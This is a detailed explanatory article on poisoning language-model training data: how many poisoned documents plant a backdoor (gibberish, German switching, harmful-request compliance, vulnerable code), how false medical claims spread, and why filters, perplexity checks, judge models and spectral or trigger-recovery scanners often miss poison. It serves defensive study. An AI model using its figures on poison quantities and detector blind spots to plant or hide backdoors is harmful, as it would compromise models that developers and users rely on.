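In several experiments, Souly and colleagues also tested the model with phrases that resembled the trigger, and measured how often it behaved normally, which they called near-trigger accuracy. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would obey harmful requests containing the trigger. It obeyed 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it, and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

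The same model did worse than the original Llama on easy science questions because of the fine-tuning, not the poison. It answered 75 of 100 correctly, while the original answered 95, but a version that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison answered only 50. Comparing the poisoned model with the original alone would have made the poison look responsible for the drop. Some of the drop was a matter of format, because the models had trouble replying with the letter of the chosen answer.

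### How much poison pretraining takes

Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could get text into the datasets developers train on. According to Souly and colleagues, the paper estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set. How much poison a model needs was a separate question, and researchers usually treated the answer as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. The amount needed would grow with the training set, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

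Wikipedia probably gives an attacker less influence now than it did then. The estimate for Dolma implies that Wikipedia supplied about 4% of its tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. Tokens and documents are different units, but the gap is very wide. However, the assumption about percentages now looks wrong, which works in the attacker's favour.

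The evidence against it comes from experiments that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. This ratio is known as "Chinchilla-optimal", because a 2022 study of a model named Chinchilla found it to be about the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice that much text.

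The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Anthropic says it chose gibberish as the planted behaviour because the aim is clear and easy to measure, and because researchers can test for it as soon as pretraining ends. They couldn't test that early for a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them.

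The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens score far higher than ordinary prose. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

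With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, which gives the following shares:

- For the smallest model, 420,000 out of 12 billion tokens is 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000.
- For the largest, 420,000 out of 260 billion tokens is 0.00016%, or about one token in 619,000.

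The poison was almost 22 times as diluted in the largest model's training data as in the smallest model's, and the attack still worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution, but they did not test this directly.

The final results alone do not show that the minimum number of poisoned documents is "near-constant" across model sizes. Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the minimum lies somewhere in between, and it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing either result. Measurements taken during training make this less likely, because the gibberish appeared after models of different sizes had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. The match was closest in the runs with 500.

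The main result is also an average perplexity rather than an attack success rate. It shows that the continuations became much stranger after the trigger, but not how many of the 300 were gibberish. Other experiments in the same paper used less compute and did measure a success rate. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had released checkpoints from throughout its training, and resumed pretraining from the halfway point, mixing in poisoned text meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% and counted how often the model switched. Once again, the success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and the percentage hardly mattered.

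Producing fluent German is a more precise change than producing gibberish, so this experiment makes it less likely that the result holds only for attacks that break a model. It is still a simple behaviour that a program can check automatically. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking malicious actions only in certain situations, would need more data.

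### Fine-tuning, and whether the backdoor lasts

The team found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where they also planted the switch to German. For the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

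But these numbers depend on the training settings. The most important seems to be the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned ones needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. Someone who slips examples into a company's dataset doesn't normally choose the learning rate, so they couldn't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment.

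Further clean training weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly as pretraining continued on clean text. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero.

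To imitate safety training, they also took the models that switched to German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and Pythia's dropped almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted and chose examples that contradicted it. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would choose such examples only by luck, unless safety training already opposes the planted behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests.

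Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not show that any of their backdoors would survive realistic later training. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later training, but those that made models obey harmful requests mostly didn't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during pretraining.

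Hu and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence with backdoors that survived clean later stages. Researchers have paid less attention to removing backdoors deliberately. Daniel Vaughan's August 2026 blog post, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, covers 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues on backdoors in agents. He calls their paper the first systematic study of its kind.

### False medical claims

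Attackers can plant more than backdoors. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine*. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team did the work at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Oermann was concerned that medical models learn from unverified web text.

In March 2025, AHRQ, the US government's health-research agency, summarized a paper on a simulated attack in which researchers planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes of text. They found that even a small amount could produce models that endangered patients. According to AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation significantly raised the chance of harmful output.

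That share falls between the two calculated above for gibberish, at about a third of the smallest model's share and six times the largest model's. The two teams counted different things as success, so their results can't be compared much further. The false medical claims had no trigger, so the usual attack success rate doesn't apply, and the poisoned model has to be compared with a clean one to show that the attack worked.

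The size of the effect is easy to misread without the clean model's rate of harmful answers. China's Ministry of State Security quoted an 11.2% rise. With a clean rate of 10%, the poisoned model's rate would be 11.1% if that rise is relative, or 21.2% if it is in percentage points.

The study also bears on two of the earlier stages. AMPLYFI reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from vulnerable parts of the dataset, such as Common Crawl. This figure measures how much of the medical material came from places where an outsider might have been able to plant something, not whether anyone did. The researchers put the false text into the dataset themselves, so they did not test whether planted pages would get past a developer's filters. AMPLYFI's figure of under $1,000 for an attack presumably leaves out the cost of pages that the filters would reject.

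The survival of the poisoning is more worrying in the medical result than in the language-switching one. According to AMPLYFI, the corrupted models still produced misinformation after supervised fine-tuning, after changes to the instructions in the prompt, and when given reliable documents to consult. Existing medical benchmarks also did not detect the poisoning.

Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the paper for the medical digest JournalFeed, considers its use of a single training dataset, The Pile, a significant limitation. The Pile dates from 2020, and developers now filter and rewrite web text much more heavily, so the same share of false text could have a different effect in a current dataset.

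### Ten examples in an hour

Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 demonstration attracted attention because it was so cheap. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in *The Register*, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user had explicitly told it not to. When that worked, she tried something more dangerous. After ten poisoned examples, the model "reliably" wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

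Paxton-Fear called the result "a proper backdoor", according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*. Strictly, a backdoor needs a trigger. The technique can plant behaviours that appear only under specific conditions, according to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, on the French site Developpez. But neither Digital Trends nor Assodigitale identifies the trigger in her experiment, or gives the rate of vulnerable code with and without it. Language models write vulnerable code fairly often without any poisoning, so "reliably" is hard to interpret without a clean model's rate for comparison.

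The demonstration seems to be known only through press reports. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which her employer, Semgrep, published the same month, argues that users can't reliably check open models for tampering, but it doesn't describe her experiment. Ten examples is still a plausible number, since Souly and colleagues needed only 20 at one of their settings, and people who fine-tune their own copy of a model control every setting.

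The security company AISLE gives more of the necessary figures for a similar demonstration. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models of different designs, which the researcher fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model without retraining all of it. When the models were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all of their outputs contained malicious code. On every other task the researcher tried, they behaved normally. The trigger here is a situation rather than a word, but these are the same two results needed for the egg model.

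The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | What counted as success | Compared with | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | Average perplexity up by more than 50 | The same model without the trigger | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia and GPT-3.5-turbo | German after a trigger | Share of prompts on which the model switched | No trigger, and in Pythia also similar phrases | Much weaker or almost gone |
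| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Share of requests that the model obeyed | No trigger, and similar phrases | Almost gone when all the poison came first |
| *Nature Medicine* study | False medical claims, no trigger | More harmful output | Clean training data | Fine-tuning did not solve the problem |
| Paxton-Fear | Code with a security flaw | Flawed code "reliably" | No figures reported | No figures reported |

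The rows of this table support different claims, though each could be called a successful poisoning. Only the language-switching and Llama experiments have both an attack success rate and a rate without the trigger. The medical study measured a general shift in answers, which can affect more people than a backdoor but is harder to attribute to any one document. Paxton-Fear showed that changing a model's behaviour can be cheap, but it isn't clear how often the change appeared or how well it stayed hidden.

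### Why the results may not carry over to commercial models

These researchers all started partway through the process, with the poison already in the training data. None of them planted text on the public web and waited for a company to train on it. There are good ethical reasons not to do that, since they would have had no control over the consequences.

Getting 250 documents into the training data is harder than it sounds. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, only about 4% of planted comments survived both the conversion to plain text and the filters. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 into the data, even if the crawler copied every page and no moderator deleted anything. The real number could be quite different, because the comments were not the same texts as the gibberish documents, and quality filters would probably remove random tokens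 more often. Still, a few thousand comments is not many for someone with a spam program.

Commercial models also train on far more data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is smaller than GPT-5.5's, would be almost 40 times larger than any in the experiment. If 250 documents of the same length were still enough to poison a model trained on it, they would make up about 0.000004% of the data, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the pattern holds at that size.

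The later training differs even more. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, whereas a commercial developer puts a model through several long stages of fine-tuning and training on ratings. Their results suggest that more clean training should generally weaken a backdoor. But Hu and colleagues found some backdoors that survived, and companies don't publish enough about their methods for outsiders to repeat them.

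GPT-3.5-turbo is a partial exception because it was a commercial model. But the researchers, as customers, poisoned only their own copy, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to poison the version everyone uses.

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security products and was arguing that the danger is serious, so it had every reason to mention any case it knew of. But it also argued that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a finished model. If that is right, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

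## Finding poisoned documents in training data

Developers run many automatic checks on training data, but most are designed to remove junk, and only some poisoned documents look like junk. A document that teaches a model to write gibberish after the word "blorvick" does, but one that recommends boiling an egg for forty minutes may be as well written as any other recipe, so these checks can miss it.

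A check's performance is measured by its detection rate, which is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean items it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Flagging items at random gives equal rates, so a useful check needs a detection rate well above its false alarm rate.

### Source and duplication

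The checks that take the least computing power use only a document's web address and text. The developer's software drops pages from blocked addresses, applies rules about language, length and symbols, and removes near-copies. Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so the software uses MinHash to reduce each one to a set of short numerical fingerprints and compares those. In *Primus* (2025), a cybersecurity training dataset, two documents count as duplicates if they share eight fingerprints in the same group.

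Deduplication would remove almost every copy of a "blorvick" document that an attacker pasted on 250 websites. But checks for bad addresses and repeated text miss varied text on respectable sites. Graf and colleagues followed planted comments through Olmo 3's filters, and deduplication made no difference to them. The other filters removed most of the pages containing these comments. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the rules about form, 40.4% of those passed the language rules, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% survived overall. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%, because the filters were mostly rejecting pages for being poor, whether or not they contained poison.

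Graf and colleagues suggest some untested checks aimed more directly at poison. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the output of three tools that people actually use against AI crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, generates new, deliberately faulty text or code at every request, which website owners can pass on to crawlers that visit their sites. Fingerprints of earlier output won't identify new output, and blocking the service's address doesn't catch what other sites pass on.

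The researchers collected 2,000 pieces of Poison Fountain's output in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About 68% had a defect, such as a false fact or broken logic. They then ran the code through a reproduction of the public filters behind StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. Of the Poison Fountain code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Filtering reduced the proportion of faulty documents only from 66.5% to 65.2%, because the filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it does what it should. Someone would still have to upload the faulty code to a public repository, because that is where StarCoder2's data comes from.

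About half of the text (50.8%) passed the filters of C4, an older public dataset, while only 0.1% passed those of DCLM, a newer one. But DCLM's filters also removed all but 0.2% of the genuine technical documentation that the researchers tried.

Filters blocked most tarpit babble, though often because of its layout. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one tarpit's pages and varied one formatting feature at a time, the share that passed the filters of FineWeb, another public dataset, ranged from 0% to 91.9%. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one page from a Nepenthes maze. At least one real attempt has therefore reached a published training set, although nothing in the experiments so far suggests that a single page of babble would change a model.

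### Odd text

A developer can also score each document for how odd its text is, usually by its perplexity, and flag everything above a threshold set using clean samples. *Cordyceps* (2026) describes this procedure for a detector adapted from ONION, an older one that measures how much a sentence's perplexity falls when one word is removed. The paper sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 500 clean examples for a false alarm rate of 5%, or at the 90th for 10%. A made-up word like "Blorvick" would score high on this test, because removing it makes almost any sentence more predictable.

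The method assumes that poison reads worse than clean text. In several recent tests it read better:

- Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for real web text.
- In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers planted in fine-tuning data averaged 7.8, against 14.1 for harmless ones.
- *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning. A threshold low enough to catch 15% of the poisoned ones also caught 18% of the clean ones.

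*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poison hidden in training data that is supposed to raise a model's test scores. On data in the style of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, a perplexity filter with a false alarm rate of at most 5% caught 2.8% of the poison, less than the roughly 5% that flagging examples at random would have caught.

A developer might instead flag unusually predictable text, and the same paper gives some support for this. Its second filter ranked examples by how badly the model predicted their answers after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. On two of three datasets, practically every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one, so flagging the lowest scores instead of the highest would have separated the two almost perfectly. But a developer has to know in advance whether poisoned examples will score high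 or low, and plenty of innocent text is predictable, such as licence terms and recipes.

Scoring smaller pieces helps a little. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) looked for dead code, meaning lines that don't affect what a program does but can serve as a trigger. Its line-by-line detector had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.14 for an ONION-style detector that used the same language model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are poisoned, so 0.28 is still poor.

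### Another model as judge

Perplexity depends on wording, so it can't be used to detect a false claim that is well written. For that, a developer can have a second language model check each example, with instructions on what to look for, and discard the ones it marks as suspicious. This can work only if the fault is visible in the example and the second model can detect it.

Some poison is easy to spot. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a judge on a standard dataset whose poisoned examples contain the made-up trigger "BadMagick". The judge first looked through 1,000 examples for suspicious themes, then searched the dataset for matches. It flagged all the poisoned examples and 6% of those without the trigger, though some of that 6% were objectionable for other reasons. A much simpler filter, which looks for words far more common than in a reference dataset, also caught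 all the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms.

Detection is much less accurate when poisoned examples look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a judge on crowdsourced fine-tuning data in which the poisoned examples were normal-looking, on-topic questions and answers. Most configurations found none of them. The best, an anomaly detector applied only to the answers, reached an F1 of 0.378 and missed most of them.

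Language models used as judges also have trouble with plain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same checklist that three people had used on Poison Fountain's output. Agreement among the people was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between the models and the people ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

A judge model's accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. The clearest figures come from a related task, detecting malicious instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B detected 11.0% of such attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. When told to act as a security analyst, it detected 93.0%, but its false alarm rate rose to 18.9%, and to 91.1% on one collection of harmless emails. Judges of training data may be less sensitive to wording,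 but rates measured with one prompt are a poor guide to performance with another.

### Outliers inside the model

When a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Texts that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations. If poisoned examples affect the model in an unusual way, their representations may differ from those of other examples even when the texts look normal.

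Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a detection method for image classifiers. It needs the training examples with their labels, a model trained on them, and a guess at the largest number of poisoned examples. For each label, the developer takes these steps:

1. Collect the representations of all the examples with that label, and treat each one as a point in space.
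2. Subtract the mean, so that the points centre on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
4. Score each point by its squared distance from zero along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the guess, and retrain the model.

The score is ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)², where *r* is the example's representation, *m* is the mean and *v* is the direction (a vector of length 1).

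Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how it works. Take four clean examples at (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0), and a poisoned one at (6,0). Their mean is (1.2, 0). Subtracting it gives (−1.2, 1), (−1.2, −1), (−0.2, 0), (−2.2, 0) and (4.8, 0). The squared horizontal values add up to 30.8 and the squared vertical ones to 2, so the points vary most in the horizontal direction. The scores are therefore the squared horizontal values:

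| Point | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (−1.2, 1) | 1.44 |
| (0,−1) | (−1.2, −1) | 1.44 |
| (1,0) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.04 |
| (−1,0) | (−2.2, 0) | 4.84 |
| (6,0), poisoned | (4.8, 0) | 23.04 |

The poisoned example clearly has the highest score. It also pulled the mean towards itself, so the harmless point at (−1,0) has the next-highest score. A developer who removed the two highest-scoring examples to be safe would also lose that harmless one.

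If the poisoned example is moved to (0.5, 0), among the others, the mean becomes (0.1, 0). The points still vary most horizontally, but only slightly more than vertically (2.2 against 2). The poisoned example scores 0.16, while the clean one at (−1, 0) scores 1.21, so removing the highest-scoring example would discard a clean example and keep the poisoned one.

Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the squared distance between the two groups' means to be at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the examples and *σ* is an upper limit on each group's standard deviation in any direction. With 5% poison, the means must be about 11*σ* apart. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, they must be about 4,900*σ* apart. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, and Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, but the guarantee is no help with poison that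 rare.

The method worked well on CIFAR-10, an image collection with 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels. As few as 250 doctored pictures made the model misclassify more than 90% of test pictures containing the trigger. After the removal step and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of a clean model's. The same calculation did not work when applied directly to the pixels, so much of the method's success came from using the model's own representations.

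*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon provided a counterexample. The method had to find 100 poisoned pictures among 800, and the researchers made this easier by specifying which category to search. It flagged 135 pictures in each test, but in most tests none of them were poisoned. The model's internal representations of the poisoned pictures were close to those of the clean ones.

Pretraining text has no labels like "cat" or "lorry", so it isn't clear which documents to compare with one another. Fine-tuning data is easier to group. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on CodeSearchNet, a dataset of program functions with descriptions. The poisoned examples taught a model to give the same false description of any function containing the trigger. The study tested three kinds of trigger, each at 1%, 5% and 10%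 of the data, with 28 detector settings.

In six of the nine cases, other settings worked better than those used in earlier studies. In one of them, where 5% of the data was poisoned, the attack success rate was still 100% after the usual clean-up but 4.29% with the best setting. The best setting depended on how much of the data was poisoned. At 1%, scoring examples along ten or more directions instead of one to three cut the average attack success rate from 97.8% to 10.8%, but at 5% and 10%, using one to three directions worked slightly better. The researchers could compare settings because they had planted the poison, whereas a developer wouldn't know how much of the data was poisoned or which result to aim for.

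They also found that the detection rate poorly predicted whether the attack still worked after filtering. Without any defence, the attack succeeded completely when only 1% of the data was poisoned, so a filter could remove most of the poison from a dataset that was 10% poisoned and still leave enough for the attack to work. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor.

The most favourable recent result comes from *ProtegoFed* (2026), which studies federated fine-tuning. In a difficult test on WebQA, a question-answering dataset, its detector found 99.08% of the poisoned examples with an F1 of 79.12%, which implies that about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. CUBE, an older detector that relies on representations from the model's last layer, missed most or all of the poisoned examples.

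### From a bad output back to its source

Training-data attribution starts with a bad output from the model, whereas the checks described so far start with the data. The developer estimates how much each training example contributed to that output, usually with an influence function. This estimates, without retraining the model, how the output would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. The developer then reads the examples with the largest estimated contributions.

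Attribution is unnecessary for the egg model, since a text search for "blorvick" would find the poisoned documents. It is more useful when the documents share no obvious wording, as with a model whose answers unexpectedly favor one aircraft manufacturer.

Using influence functions to find poisoned examples assumes that those examples had an unusually large effect on the output, and that the estimates are accurate enough to show it. The second assumption is doubtful. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that the best existing influence functions, applied directly, failed to identify poisoned examples accurately in deep neural networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports tests on backdoors planted in fine-tuning data. Influence functions had more success with a single trigger, but their accuracy fell considerably as the number of triggers grew. Looking for training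 examples whose representations resembled that of the bad output worked better.

Even perfect attribution would miss any backdoor that nobody had triggered. Attribution can be used to investigate a known problem, but not to screen a dataset before training.

The rates below come from the recent tests that allow a comparison between poisoned and clean items. Zhang and colleagues count an item as detected if a filter removed it for any reason.

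| Test | Data and poison | Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | MMLU-style questions with a backdoor | Perplexity | 2.8% | At most 5% |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Poisoned reasoning examples | Perplexity | 15% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faulty code from Poison Fountain | StarCoder2's filters | 6.4% | 5.0% of GitHub code |
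| Zhang and colleagues | Faulty text from Poison Fountain | C4's filters | 49.2% | 44.7% of technical documentation |
| Draganov and colleagues | Examples with the trigger "BadMagick" | Language model as judge | 100% | 6% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Examples with the trigger "BadMagick" | Word frequency | 100% | 0% |

A made-up trigger word is evidently easy to find when it occurs often enough. In the other rows, the checks do about as well as chance, or worse.

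### A million false alarms

Even a detector far better than most of these would be hard to use on a pretraining set. Suppose the set has one billion documents and 250 are poisoned, a number that was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A detector that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean documents would still flag about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. At a minute each, reading all the flagged documents would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

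For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in four million. A test on 500 clean samples is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

A reported "false positive rate" can hide this problem, depending on how the paper defines the term. Most researchers use it for the share of clean documents that get flagged, which is 0.1% in the example above. Le and colleagues use it for the share of flagged documents that are clean, which is 99.98% for the same detector.

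Developers could reasonably delete the flagged documents without reading them, since they already discard most of the text they collect. When *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters of RefinedWeb, a public web dataset, only 13% of the text was left. Losing another 0.1% would hardly matter, unless the false alarms were concentrated in something valuable, such as technical documentation.

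How well deletion works still depends on the detection rate. At the rates in the MMLU test, a filter would remove up to 50 million clean documents and seven of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter that caught 90% would be a real obstacle, but an attacker could make up for it by getting 2,500 poisoned documents to the filter instead of 250. Developers could also pass the flagged documents to a slower, more careful check. A judge with a 6% false alarm rate would reduce a million wrongly flagged documents to 60,000, unless it made the same mistakes as the first detector, which it probably would for some kinds of text.

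Automatic deletion also destroys evidence of poisoning attempts. If nobody reviews what a filter removed, these attempts go unnoticed and are left out of incident counts.

### Why the trained model needs checking too

Draganov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that some poisoning of fine-tuning data can survive data-level defences, even when the defender knows how the attack works. They recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data.

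False alarms are easier to manage when testing a finished model than when screening its training data. A 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 50 million of a billion clean documents, which is unworkable. A developer testing one clean model would face a one-in-twenty chance of a needless investigation, which most could handle. Testing the model also measures its behaviour directly, which matters because poisoned documents that got through the filters may have had no effect on it.

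Checking models involves the same trade-off between detection and false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that tries to name the task an attacker has poisoned. It named the right task for as many as 72 models at lenient settings, but for only 27 at settings strict enough to raise no false alarms on one group of 30 clean models.

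## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary questions won't set off the backdoor in the egg model, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A made-up word is roughly three tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, and testing every five-token trigger would take ten billion times as long.

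A tester rarely needs the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models, then tested them with random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and sometimes a vertical bar was enough. Far fewer fragments worked on Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

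That makes the search easier than checking all 10¹⁵ possibilities, but there are still far too many to guess. Practical methods narrow the search by using traces that the poisoning leaves in the model's output, internal activity or weights.

### Reconstructing the planted output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted output, called the target, instead of the trigger. It assumes that the attacker trained the model to produce the same target whenever the trigger appears. Because a language model writes one token at a time, this training also teaches it to predict each token of the target from the ones before. The model can do this without the trigger, so a tester who supplies the start of the target can get the model to finish it.

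The paper derives an approximate lower bound on the strength of the link. If the tester supplies the first *t* − 1 tokens of a target that is *m* tokens long, the average probability of the correct next token should be at least about

ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training examples and V is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the full target a probability of α on poisoned examples and the correct reply a probability of β on clean ones. For one model, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and the target had ten tokens, so the bound for the last token is 0.78. The small share of poison has little effect on the bound because the formula spreads the clean examples' remaining probability over the vocabulary, which makes the last term tiny.

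The tester doesn't know how the target begins, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and add the same token to each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the likeliest token to the answer and repeat. If several tokens are about equally likely, look one step ahead and choose the one with the most predictable continuation. If the model is very uncertain, give up on this starting token.
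4. Average the probabilities along the finished sequence to get its Q-score.
5. Flag the model if the highest Q-score passes a threshold.

The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one poisoned model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A simpler version of the method therefore chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

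BAIT needs the probabilities of the next tokens but not the weights, so a customer can use it if the company's interface reveals those probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older methods, which they adapted for the comparison, averaged 0.61. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models produce their target output with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

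The method depends on the backdoor producing the same reply every time. It would probably miss the egg model, which outputs different random letters each time, so the start of one reply can't be used to predict the rest.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the research in February, describes it as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models. The tester needs the model's files, including the weights, and has to run the model but not retrain it. The scanner exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples, and that poisoned ones seem especially easy to extract:

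1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Do this with 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data.
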